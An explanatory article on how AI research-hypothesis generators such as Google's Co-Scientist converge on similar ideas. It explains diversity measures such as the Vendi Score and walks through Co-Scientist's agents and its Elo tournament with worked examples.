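# How AI systems that generate research hypotheses try to stay diverse: Google's Co-Scientist, the AI Scientist and related systems

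## What it means for a hypothesis generator to converge, and how variety is measured

A hypothesis generator is a computer program that proposes explanations or research ideas for scientists to test. Recent ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Google's Co-Scientist uses several cooperating agents to refine hypotheses, while Sakana AI's AI Scientist also runs experiments and writes up the results as a paper. A researcher gives such a system a goal, such as finding a better electrolyte for solid-state batteries, and the system returns proposals.

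Most of these systems work in a cycle. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes idea generation as generating, refining and evaluating hypotheses. The system prompts a language model for many candidates, prompts it again as a critic to review them, ranks them, and rewrites the better ones for the next round. Each of these roles is filled by an agent, which is a language model with instructions and sometimes tools. The underlying model is called the base model, and the program that controls the prompts and selects which outputs to keep is called the scaffold. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) finds that many systems share the same few parts, including literature search, a critic, repeated refinement against that critic, and a shared memory.

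A system's hypothesis pool is the set of hypotheses it holds at a given moment. Convergence is the narrowing of that pool toward a few similar ideas, and researchers call a severe case diversity collapse. Some narrowing is intended, since a laboratory can test only a handful of proposals. Narrowing becomes a problem when it happens before there is any evidence about which direction is right, or when the pool had little variety to begin with. Breadth here means how many distinct ideas a system produces for one research goal and how different they are from one another.

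### Why one model repeats itself

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the text is complete. Asking the same question a hundred times therefore draws a hundred answers from the same distribution, rather than working through a list of different ideas. Suppose a model proposes one idea half of the time and each of fifty others one time in a hundred. Ten requests then yield about six distinct ideas on average, a hundred requests about 33, and a thousand nearly all 51, after which further requests return almost only repeats.

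Bisht and colleagues attribute the lopsidedness to training. Models learn from the published literature, much of which covers a few popular approaches. Developers then tune the models on people's preferences between answers, and Bisht and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this step narrowed the range of outputs. They worry that models proposing solid-state electrolytes will keep returning to two familiar families of material, LLZO and NASICON, and neglect less studied chemistries.

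An experiment at Stanford University showed how far the repetition can go, though it is now out of date as a test of what models can do. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a model's ideas with those of expert researchers. The team expected good ideas to be rare, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write as many as possible, producing 4,000 short "seed" ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research, such as factuality or coding. Each prompt contained six worked examples and ten papers picked at random from the most relevant ones. It also listed the titles of all earlier ideas and told the model to avoid them.

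Si and colleagues found duplicates by comparing the ideas' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8, a threshold the team chose after looking at sample pairs. Removing duplicates left about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the running total of distinct ideas leveled off.

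The count of 200 depends partly on the rule for removing duplicates. An idea is removed if it resembles any earlier one, including those already removed, so a chain of small variations can eliminate ideas that have little in common with any that remain. A higher similarity threshold, say 0.9, would have left more. Nobody collected 4,000 ideas per topic from people for comparison, and theirs would surely start to repeat too. Still, the prompt included the earlier titles and an instruction not to repeat them, and by the end of the run the model was adding hardly any new ideas.

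### Three measures of variety

A duplicate count stands or falls with its threshold. Researchers therefore often summarise the whole pool instead. The simplest way is to take every pair of ideas, compute the cosine distance between them (one minus the cosine similarity), and average. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, use this measure for a study of 45,000 machine-generated research ideas. For N ideas with embeddings **z**₁ to **z**ₙ, each scaled to length 1, the mean pairwise cosine distance is

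$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \mathbf{z}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}_j\right)$$

It is 0 if all the ideas are identical and 1 if every pair stands at right angles.

Shannon entropy works with categories instead of distances. A person or a model first sorts the ideas into kinds, for instance by the mechanism they propose. If p_c is the share of the pool in category c, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

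Entropy (H) is 0 when one category contains every idea and highest when the ideas are spread evenly across categories. Its exponential, e^H, is easier to interpret because it is an effective number of categories. A pool with an e^H of 3 is as varied as one with three equally common kinds of idea.

The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), also gives an effective number but needs no categories. One fills a table K with the similarity between every two of the n ideas, with 1s along the diagonal, since each idea is identical to itself. One then divides the table by n and computes its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue is the share of the pool that lies along one independent direction of meaning. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

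$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Dividing by n makes the eigenvalues sum to 1, as the definition in *VendiRL* (2025) shows, and entropy is defined only for shares that sum to 1. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a comparison of diversity measures, the score runs from 1, when all the ideas are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common.

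Take four ideas that form two identical pairs, with the pairs wholly unlike each other. Each row of K then has two 1s and two 0s. The eigenvalues of K/4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0, their entropy is ln 2, and the Vendi Score is 2. Of the six possible pairs of ideas, two lie at distance 0 and four at distance 1, so the mean distance is 4/6, or 0.67. If all four ideas are unlike, the eigenvalues are ¼ each, the score is 4 and the mean distance is 1. Some other pools, worked out the same way, show where the two measures part:

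| Pool | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four wholly unlike ideas | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2 |
| Three identical ideas and one unlike them | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Four identical ideas | 0 | 1 |
| 100 ideas in two identical groups of 50 | 0.51 | 2 |

The last pool contains two distinct ideas, like the pool with two pairs, but its mean distance is lower because it has more repeats of each idea. Mean distance measures how spread out the ideas are. It doesn't measure how many there are, and in pools with many repeats it changes with the size of the pool.

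In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to compare sets of research proposals two at a time and judge which was more varied. The Vendi Score agreed with the experts in 87% of cases, and mean pairwise distance in 81%. These results are good support for using either measure to rank pools by variety. However, a scientist would not necessarily count five distinct ideas in a pool with a Vendi Score of 5, and Wang and colleagues warn that two proposals with different wording can share the same scientific approach.

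### Different models, similar answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much more varied answers become when several models are asked instead of one. They put 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations to more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. Every model answered each question fifty times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness. Within a single model, the average similarity among the fifty answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it was hardly lower, at 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 models' answers to each question and picked out the fifty most similar. These came from about eight models, whereas they would have come from just one if each model had its own style and ideas.

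How striking a similarity of 0.8 is depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compare it with random pairs of answers, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, though they note in the revised text of their study that this is only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to one question will look alike even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they measured pairs that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Those shared features don't explain the whole effect, since the same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often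 as these different-idea pairs. There is no human baseline, because Schaeffer and colleagues dropped a small pilot with crowd workers after suspecting that most of the answers came from language models.

Sorting the answers into categories makes that example easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each of 750 fresh metaphors compares time to, and 80.5% used a river. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but answers that offered several metaphors raised that figure considerably. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, it was 1.86.

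The closest test using scientific hypotheses rather than metaphors comes from Bisht and colleagues. They gave 12 leading models from four providers the full text of 50 papers on materials and 52 on biology, and asked for new hypotheses to extend each paper. They compared ten hypotheses from one model with ten from ten different models. The Vendi Score, out of a possible 10, was 2.9 for the single model and 3.6 for the ten models on materials, and 2.6 and 3.1 on biology.

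The low scores call for the same caution as the 0.8. Ten ideas with a pairwise similarity of 0.70, the level Schaeffer and colleagues found for different answers to one prompt, have a Vendi Score of only about 3.2 when it is computed from cosine similarity. A score near 3 therefore doesn't necessarily mean there are three ideas. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence, and it is small, since nine more models added less than one effective hypothesis.

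Newer models do not clearly repeat themselves less. Schaeffer and colleagues ran the within-model test on 15 models, most of them more recent than those in the original study, and found an average similarity of 0.805. Wang and colleagues compared the 2025 and 2026 versions of four model families. When the models received only a research topic, the mean distance between their ideas rose slightly, by 0.027, but Qwen's ideas became more varied while Nemotron's became less varied. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) ran six models through 100 rounds each of an automated research task. Most of them drifted back to directions they had already explored, but Kimi K3 kept exploring new ones.

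The largest comparison with human researchers had a similar result. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models in four areas of computer science and scored each set by how rarely a proposal shares its problem, approach or other main parts with its nearest neighbours. Human researchers' 2026 papers on machine learning systems scored 85 out of 100. Models given only the area's name and definition scored far lower, and newer models did not always score higher: Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) scored 35, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) 17 and K2 Horizon (September 2026) 49.

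The models' input seems to matter more than their release date. When Zhong and colleagues assigned topics to the agents and let later agents read earlier proposals, K2 Horizon reached 84.6, almost the human level, although no set of proposals in any area quite reached that level. Reading widely was not enough by itself. With assigned directions, four of the six models cited literature up to three times as varied as the human papers did, but their proposals were still more repetitive than the human papers.

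Other studies of prompting have found partly similar results. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a plain prompt produced the least varied ideas, and combining assigned personas with step-by-step reasoning produced the most varied. The paper includes replications on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that 300 ideas sampled one by one from Claude amounted to 56.5 effective distinct ideas. Asking for ideas in batches led the model to use many more concepts, but about 82% of the ideas still had a near-duplicate.

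Schaeffer and colleagues found that reworded prompts greatly raised the embedding measures, but the effective number of ideas, based on a model's labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Greater spread in the embeddings can come from livelier wording rather than from more ideas.

### Breadth, novelty and quality

Variety within a run is how much the ideas from one execution of the system differ, and variety across runs is how much the ideas from separate executions differ when the goal is the same. One can rise while the other falls. Wang and colleagues gave models sets of eight papers as a starting point and collected several ideas from each set. Ideas from the same set were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas generated without papers. In a subset they analyzed more closely, one or two papers dominated nearly four in five ideas. But when they pooled ideas from ten different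 sets, four of the five methods for choosing papers gave 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than using no papers. If each set stands for a run, variety fell within runs but, with most methods, rose across them. Chen and colleagues, who found that interaction among agents can reduce variety, saw the opposite pattern, in which ideas became more varied within single discussions while the pool from many discussions became less varied.

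Novelty measures how an idea differs from the published literature, not from the other ideas in the pool, so a system could propose one unpublished idea two hundred times and score well every time. The generator in the Stanford experiment came close to this, as about 95% of its output was near-repeats. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the model, still gave its ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for ideas by human experts.

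Variety doesn't determine the quality of the best idea, since a narrow pool may contain an excellent hypothesis and a broad one may contain nothing worth an experiment. Wang and colleagues found that methods of choosing papers led to similar average quality even when their effects on variety were quite different. Novelty isn't a reliable measure of quality either. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out human or machine ideas, each spending more than 100 hours on one. When reviewers scored the finished projects blind, the human ideas scored higher on many measures. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, however, reviewers rated the chance of success at 54 out of 100 for machine proposals that resembled some human paper and at 47 for those that resembled none. A report that a system's top-ranked hypothesis got better during a run,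 or that one of its proposals worked in the laboratory, is therefore evidence about the best idea but doesn't show how broadly the system searched.

Variety can also be lost when the pool is ranked into a shortlist. Ranking usually scores each hypothesis on its own merits, not on what it adds to those ranked above it. With 200 hypotheses, twenty for each of ten mechanisms, a judge's mild preference for one mechanism can fill the whole top ten with it. If hypotheses about the same mechanism count as identical and those about different mechanisms count as completely dissimilar, the pool has a Vendi Score of 10 and the shortlist a score of 1. Bisht and colleagues make the related point that critics and re-ranking only reorder what the base model has already produced.

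The choice of judge affects which ideas the scientist sees. Si and colleagues ranked their surviving ideas in a five-round tournament, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet choosing the better proposal in each pair. Si also picked the best of the model's ideas by hand. Only 17 of the 49 hand-picked ideas were also among those the tournament chose.

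## Google's Co-Scientist: how its agents widen and narrow the pool of hypotheses

Co-Scientist consists of six specialised agents and a Supervisor that coordinates them, all running on Google's Gemini models. A scientist enters a research goal and gets back ranked hypotheses, proposals for testing them, and an overview of the directions they cover. Google first described the system in February 2025, when it ran on Gemini 2.0. According to Nature Asia, a later account appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. On the same day, Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced Hypothesis Generation, an experimental tool that gives individual researchers access to the system.

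Google has not released the code. According to Scripps AI Enablement's reference page *Co-Scientist (Google)*, the *Nature* article's supplementary notes do contain pseudocode and the agents' prompts. Outsiders can therefore study how the parts fit together and which ones could widen or narrow the hypothesis pool, but they can't switch one part off and count the ideas to measure how strongly it acts in a real run.

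Since May, Schmidgall and colleagues have extended Co-Scientist to work with physical experiments, including a semi-automated reactor for making thin materials (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, 2026).

### From a research goal to a queue of tasks

Suppose a liver specialist asks for new ways to reverse liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Co-Scientist first turns the request into a research plan that lists the scientist's preferences, the qualities a good hypothesis should have, and any constraints. By default, the system looks for hypotheses that fit the goal and are plausible, novel and testable. A constraint the scientist sets, such as "use only approved drugs", narrows the pool before the agents generate any hypotheses.

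The Supervisor then breaks the work into tasks (writing a hypothesis, reviewing one, running a match between two, improving one) and puts them in a queue. Worker processes take tasks from the queue and run the agent for each one. They don't wait for one another, so a new hypothesis can arrive after older ones have been through many reviews and matches. A shared memory holds the results, which lets the system run for a long time and restart after a failure.

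The Supervisor periodically counts the hypotheses written and those still waiting for review, and checks how far the tournament has progressed. It also compares how well different ways of producing hypotheses work, such as writing new ones from scratch and improving old ones. It uses these figures to decide how often to run each agent.

That last comparison matters for breadth because a polished version of an existing hypothesis will often beat a rough first attempt at a new one. A judge sees more detail and fewer gaps in the polished version. If the Supervisor gives more work to whichever method wins more matches, effort will shift from new ideas to polishing. The win rate measures the quality of individual hypotheses, not whether a method adds unfamiliar ideas to the pool. The shift could still be sensible, since a scientist wants good hypotheses.

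### Four ways to write a first hypothesis

The Generation agent proposes some initial areas to focus on and writes the first hypotheses. It has four strategies.

In literature exploration, the agent searches the web, reads and summarises relevant articles, and builds a hypothesis on the summary. Google DeepMind says the system can also draw on specialised databases such as ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules, and UniProt, which covers proteins. Searching brings in material that the base model might not produce unprompted, but it can also keep the hypotheses close to whatever the search returns first, much as a shared set of papers narrowed the ideas in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

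The agent can also simulate a debate among experts. The published prompt has the model open with three distinct hypotheses. In later turns it asks questions, looks for weaknesses and proposes improvements, usually for three to five turns and never for more than ten. The debate ends with a single finished hypothesis. Debates add variety to the pool only if they produce different hypotheses, but they all run on the same base model with the same goal.

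In a third strategy, the agent looks for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true, breaks them into smaller ones, and assembles these into a complete hypothesis. For liver fibrosis, it might start from the assumption that scar-producing cells can return to a resting state, then look for the signal that would have to stop for that to happen. The agent can build several chains of assumptions from one goal, and a chain can lead to a mechanism that no single article proposes.

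The fourth strategy, research expansion, is the most directly concerned with breadth. The agent reads the existing hypotheses and the Meta-review agent's overview of research directions, and looks for areas the pool has not yet covered. If most of the fibrosis hypotheses concern one signalling pathway, it could propose looking at the immune system or the gut instead.

Research expansion has two weak points. First, the overview synthesizes only the top-ranked hypotheses, so it may omit areas where every hypothesis did badly, and the agent could mistake these for unexplored areas or never think of them. Second, the base model has to come up with the alternatives itself. The older model that Si and colleagues tested ran out of new ideas even when given a list of its earlier ones. Co-Scientist's agent has a far more capable base model and more information, since it sees whole hypotheses and a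 summary of the field, but it is still looking for gaps in its own output.

### Reviews that remove hypotheses

A new hypothesis goes to the Reflection agent, which acts as a peer reviewer. The agent first does a quick review without outside tools and discards hypotheses that are plainly flawed, unsafe or already known. It then gives the rest a full review, searching the literature and checking their correctness, quality and novelty.

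The agent examines some hypotheses more closely. In deep verification, it splits a hypothesis into its assumptions, splits those again, and checks each piece separately, without the surrounding argument. It then considers whether any false assumption is essential to the hypothesis. A hypothesis with a mistake can survive and be repaired unless its central claim is false. Another kind of review simulates the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step to find where it would fail.

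The agent also tests hypotheses against observations in published articles. Its prompt tells it to choose one of five verdicts: the observation already has an explanation, other explanations are more likely, the hypothesis supplies a missing piece, the observation is neutral, or it disproves the hypothesis. This review can help an unusual hypothesis by giving it credit for explaining a puzzling result. Later in the run, the agent revises its reviews using findings from the tournament.

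According to Google DeepMind, Co-Scientist uses most of its computation to verify hypotheses. This makes the surviving claims more trustworthy, but most of the effort goes into ideas the system already has.

Reviews that discard hypotheses can still make the pool more varied. If a model gives one idea half of the time and splits the other half evenly among fifty more, the effective number of ideas, measured by entropy, is about 14. If the most common idea is already in the literature and the novelty check removes it every time, the remaining fifty are equally common and the effective number rises to 50. Language models are most likely to repeat familiar answers, so the novelty check tends to remove the ideas that are repeated most.

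The plausibility check can make the pool of hypotheses less diverse. The agents that write and review hypotheses run on the same family of models, so both may treat a hypothesis that contradicts the usual view of a disease as an error. This risk is greatest in the first review, where the reviewing agent can't search for supporting evidence. The novelty check can also let through many versions of one unpublished idea.

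### How the tournament ranks what survives

The Ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time and gives each one an Elo rating, a score that chess federations use for players. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. Before a match between hypotheses A and B, with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is A's predicted chance of winning if there are no draws. It is 0.5 when the ratings are equal and about 0.76 when A is 200 points ahead. After the match, the new rating of A is

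$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The update constant K determines how far one result can move a rating. A win over a stronger opponent earns more than a win over a weaker one, and the loser gives up exactly the number of points that the winner gains.

Google DeepMind compares the tournament to AlphaGo and AlphaStar, earlier Google systems that played Go and the video game StarCraft II. The rules of those games determine the winner, but in Co-Scientist a language model chooses it, so a high rating means that the model often preferred a hypothesis to its opponents. For top-ranked entries, the Ranking agent simulates a panel of experts who debate the two hypotheses over several turns. It compares lower-ranked ones in a single turn. The debates also reduce the effect of the order in which the model reads the hypotheses.

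The judge receives a review of each hypothesis, which may include numerical scores. Its prompt includes an instruction to disregard those scores because they may not be comparable across reviews. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the judge considers both hypotheses together. But comparing every pair takes much more computation as the pool grows, since five hypotheses make 10 pairs and 200 make 19,900.

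The agent therefore chooses which matches to run. It is more likely to pair similar hypotheses than dissimilar ones, and it gives priority to new and top-ranked hypotheses. These preferences make sense because two versions of the same proposal are easier to compare than a drug and a diet, new hypotheses need matches before their ratings mean anything, and ranking mistakes near the top affect what the scientist reads.

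Giving new hypotheses priority matters because they all start at a rating of 1200, however late they arrive. Suppose K is 32 and the leaders have reached 1400. A new hypothesis earns about 24 points for its first win over a leader, and less for each later win as its own rating rises. It needs ten wins in a row against opponents rated 1400 to pass 1400. Without extra matches, a good idea that arrived late would probably still be in the middle of the table when the run ended. The same priorities leave older hypotheses in the middle of the table with few matches, so one that loses early, perhaps in a single quick comparison, may have little chance to recover.

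### What the Proximity agent does

The Ranking agent relies on the Proximity agent to identify similar hypotheses. The Proximity agent estimates how similar hypotheses are and links similar ones in a proximity graph. The estimate depends on the research goal. For example, two proposals for the same drug might count as close if the goal is to choose a drug, but as further apart if the goal is to explain how scarring starts.

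The system uses the graph to group related hypotheses into clusters, remove duplicates and arrange matches in the tournament. The graph also helps the scientist see the range of ideas and find hypotheses related to one that interests them. The Proximity agent doesn't write hypotheses.

Google DeepMind lists the agent under generating ideas and says its clustering helps ensure diverse and comprehensive exploration. Google Cloud's documentation for business customers, *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, mentions only organising matches and removing duplicates. The second description is closer to what the agent can do by itself. Clustering can show that forty fibrosis hypotheses fall into five groups and that thirty of them concern the same pathway, but it can't show a sixth group that nobody has proposed, because the graph contains only existing hypotheses. Exploration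 becomes more diverse only if another agent or the scientist responds to the clusters by writing something different.

Removing duplicates has a more direct effect, which depends on how similar two hypotheses must be for the system to treat them as one. If moderate similarity is enough, the system would merge proposals that a laboratory would test with different experiments. Requiring them to be nearly identical would leave many close variants in the tournament, where they could take up several places.

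### Four variants and one unrelated idea

To see how that happens, suppose a small tournament has a pool of five hypotheses for the fibrosis goal. Four of them, A1 to A4, propose blocking TGF-β, a signaling protein that drives scarring, each at a different point. The fifth, B, proposes that bacterial products leaking from the gut keep the scarring going. A1 to A4 differ enough that none is removed as a duplicate. All five start with a rating of 1200, and the update constant is assumed to be 32, a common value in chess.

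Because similar hypotheses meet more often, the four variants play one another first. Suppose the judge always prefers the one with the lower number:

1. A1 beats A2. Both were at 1200, so the expected score was 0.5 and 16 points change hands. A1 rises to 1216 and A2 falls to 1184.
2. A3 beats A4 and the same happens, leaving A3 at 1216 and A4 at 1184.
3. A1 beats A3, both at 1216. A1 is now at 1232 and A3 is back at 1200.
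4. A2 beats A4, both at 1184. A2 returns to 1200 and A4 drops to 1168.
5. A1 beats A4. A1 was the favourite, with an expected score of 0.59, so it gains only 13 points and reaches 1245. A4 falls to 1155.
6. A2 beats A3, both at 1200, which puts A2 at 1216 and A3 at 1184.

B has not been in a match yet, so its rating is still 1200. It ranks third, behind A1 and A2, although no judge has compared it with either. The next table gives the ratings now and after two possible continuations.

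| Hypothesis | After the six matches | If B then beats A1 | If B instead loses to A1 and then to A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1245 | 1227 | 1259 |
| A2 | 1216 | 1216 | 1231 |
| A3 | 1184 | 1184 | 1184 |
| A4 | 1155 | 1155 | 1155 |
| B | 1200 | 1218 | 1171 |

If B beats A1, B still ranks second, because one loss doesn't cancel A1's three earlier wins over related hypotheses. B would probably overtake A1 with more matches, but the run has to continue long enough for them to happen.

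If B loses to A1 and A2, the top three places all go to variants of one idea. A3 ranks above B even though the two were never compared and A3's only win was over A4.

The variants also have an advantage in numbers, because four of the five hypotheses are versions of one idea and only one is the gut hypothesis. If the judge had no preference and ranked the five at random, variants would take both of the top two places 60% of the time and all of the top three 40% of the time.

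If each cluster got one place before any got a second, a shortlist of two would contain A1 and B in all three columns. Other research systems use selection rules like this. Google doesn't mention such a rule in its descriptions of the Ranking agent, but a scientist who browses the clusters could still find B.

### Why ratings from separate clusters are hard to compare

B's position after the first six matches illustrates a general problem with Elo ratings. The expected score of a match depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If every hypothesis in a cluster gained 100 points, the predictions for matches inside that cluster would stay the same. So only matches against other clusters can show whether the whole cluster is rated too high or too low.

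Matches inside a cluster also leave its average rating unchanged, because the winner gains as many points as the loser loses. The four variants in the example still average 1200 after their six matches, whatever their quality. If a cluster of four good hypotheses and a cluster of four bad ones each held only internal matches, with the same pattern of results, both leaders would be rated 1245.

Correcting this would take many matches between clusters. Suppose each cluster has ten hypotheses, both clusters average 1200, and members of the stronger one would win 76% of matches against members of the weaker one. The averages should then be 200 points apart. At first, each match between the clusters moves about eight points, on average, from the weaker to the stronger. Spread over ten hypotheses on each side, this widens the gap between the averages by less than two points. With K at 32 and little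 variation within the clusters, it would take nearly 90 such matches for the gap to reach 100 points. A single hypothesis adjusts much faster, because each of its matches changes its own rating by the full amount.

Co-Scientist's ratings could still be accurate despite these figures. Because it prefers to match similar hypotheses, matches between clusters are less frequent, but they can still happen, and top-ranked hypotheses from different clusters may well meet because both have priority. A comparison between clusters is more trustworthy when a run contains more of these matches.

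Pairing similar hypotheses can also help to preserve variety. Suppose a second cluster, C1 to C4, has the same pattern of internal results as the TGF-β variants, and the judge would pick any TGF-β variant over any member of C. If the two clusters never play each other, A1 and C1 both stand at 1245, and a shortlist of two contains one of each. If opponents are drawn at random, all four variants will eventually rise above all four members of C, and the shortlist will contain A1 and A2. Matches among close relatives lower most of their ratings and leave one leader per cluster. But the shortlist in this example is varied only because the two clusters have not yet been compared, so the judge's preference has not affected the ratings. Pairing similar hypotheses also does little for a hypothesis like B, which has no relatives to beat.

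### Six ways to build on the leaders

The ratings decide more than the order of the final list, because the Evolution agent uses them to choose its raw material. It has six strategies for writing new hypotheses from existing ones:

- **Grounding.** The agent looks for weaknesses in a hypothesis, searches the literature and fills in missing steps.
- **Coherence and feasibility.** It fixes problems in the logic or makes the proposal easier to carry out.
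- **Inspiration.** It writes a new hypothesis prompted by one or more of the leaders.
- **Combination.** It merges the best parts of several leading hypotheses.
- **Simplification.** It strips a hypothesis down so that a laboratory can test it more easily.
- **Out-of-box thinking.** It moves away from a group of existing hypotheses and writes a divergent one.

Grounding, feasibility work and simplification mostly produce hypotheses similar to the original. If A1 leads the tournament, the agent might add a delivery method, then propose a cheaper experiment, then a version with fewer steps. These changes could help a scientist who already wants to pursue A1, but they add little breadth to the pool.

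Combination is less straightforward. A hybrid of A1 and B might propose that leaking bacterial products activate TGF-β. This hypothesis is distinct and possibly better than either parent, but it resembles both. Two wholly unlike ideas have a Vendi Score of 2. Adding a third exactly halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, lowers the score to 1.89. Repeated combination fills in the space between existing ideas but doesn't extend the pool beyond them.

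The out-of-box thinking strategy is meant to go beyond existing hypotheses, but its published prompt is more conservative than its name suggests. The model receives the research goal, the criteria for a good hypothesis and a set of existing hypotheses. It first introduces the field, then summarises recent findings with attention to approaches that have worked, and then identifies promising avenues. It then writes a single original hypothesis, drawing on the supplied ideas by analogy. The prompt instructs the model to "think out-of-the-box" and not to copy the supplied ideas or merely combine existing methods.

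The prompt uses the existing hypotheses as inspiration, although the strategy is meant to move away from them. Analogies can still produce very different hypotheses. But a model given a hypothesis about blocking a signal that causes scarring might propose blocking a signal that protects the scar from natural repair. The mechanism is new, but both hypotheses rest on the assumption that the answer lies in blocking a signal. A prompt could instead list the mechanisms already in the pool and require a different one. That would force a bigger change but could also produce weaker proposals, which may be why the designers preferred analogy.

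The order of the steps has a similar effect. A model that has just summarised the successful approaches in a field has those approaches in its context when it starts to write hypotheses. This should help it avoid contradicting well-established findings, but it also makes the standard approaches more prominent just when the model is supposed to depart from them.

Whatever the strategy, the result enters the pool as a new hypothesis with a rating of 1200. It doesn't replace its parent or inherit the parent's rating. Google's researchers chose this design to protect good hypotheses from bad revisions. If a revision introduces an error, it will lose matches, and the original will still be in the pool.

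### The same feedback for every agent

The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and tournament debates and summarizes recurring criticisms. It is prompted to draw lessons for future proposals, not to evaluate individual ones. The system appends the summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round. The base model is not retrained, so the system learns during a run only through text.

Suppose many reviews include the objection that a proposed compound wouldn't reach the scar-producing cells. The Generation and Evolution agents will then take delivery into account, and the Reflection agent will check for it more consistently. Reviews will be less likely to miss a real delivery problem, as some did before, and the hypotheses should improve.

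The drawback is that the summary can make the agents' judgments more alike. It steers the agent that writes hypotheses away from features the reviewers often criticize, and it prompts the reviewers to look for those same features. Some types of hypothesis may disappear because they attract a common objection, even where it doesn't apply. The gut hypothesis (B), for example, might not need a compound to reach the scar-producing cells, since a treatment could act in the gut. B will look incomplete if the summary treats delivery to the liver as a general requirement.

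Shared feedback can also widen the pool. If the recurring criticism is that too many proposals target TGF-β, appending it to every prompt is an efficient way to steer the agents toward other targets. But a reviewer normally sees only one hypothesis and the literature, and a judge sees only two hypotheses, so neither is likely to notice repetition across the whole pool. The Proximity agent has the information needed to make that criticism.

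The Meta-review agent also writes a research overview, which groups the top-ranked hypotheses into research areas, explains why each area matters and suggests experiments. The overview goes back to the Generation agent during the run, and the scientist reads it at the end. Grouping by area encourages a broader presentation than a list of ratings would. But the overview is built from the top-ranked hypotheses, so if those are all variants of one idea, the agent has little to group. For example, blocking TGF-β at three different points could appear as three research areas.

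### Where the design widens the pool and where it narrows it

Most of Co-Scientist's agents can act in both directions. The following table sorts their effects by what the design would lead one to expect.

| Component | Pushes toward variety | Pushes toward convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Runs several lines of work in parallel | Can shift effort to the methods that win |
| Generation agent | Looks for unexplored areas; opens debates with three distinct ideas | Ends each debate with one hypothesis |
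| Reflection agent | Removes familiar, already published answers | May remove ideas that the base model finds implausible |
| Ranking agent | Gives new hypotheses priority in matches | Gives leaders priority and more careful debates |
| Proximity agent | Removes duplicates and displays clusters | None directly, though its graph makes matches between clusters rarer |
| Evolution agent | Writes divergent hypotheses | Refines and combines the leaders |
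| Meta-review agent | Can point out repetition; describes several research areas | Appends the same feedback to every agent's prompt |

Counting the entries would be a misleading way to judge the balance between widening and narrowing, because they don't carry equal weight. Only one of the six Evolution strategies is meant to diverge, but the Supervisor could run it half of the time or almost never. One out-of-box hypothesis that opens up a new field would add more breadth than a dozen refinements remove. The balance will also vary with the scientist's goal. A request for a drug that blocks one named protein leaves little room for variety in any of the agents.

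The pushes toward convergence reinforce one another, unlike most of the pushes toward diversity. A leading cluster supplies material for new hypotheses, which enter the tournament, and more of them finish near the top. If the Evolution agent writes two more TGF-β variants, the pool has six variants and one gut hypothesis. Even if the judge has no preference, the chance that variants take all of the top three places rises from 40% to 57%. Research expansion and out-of-box thinking have no comparable loop. A divergent hypothesis gets further attention only if it wins matches against better-developed rivals.

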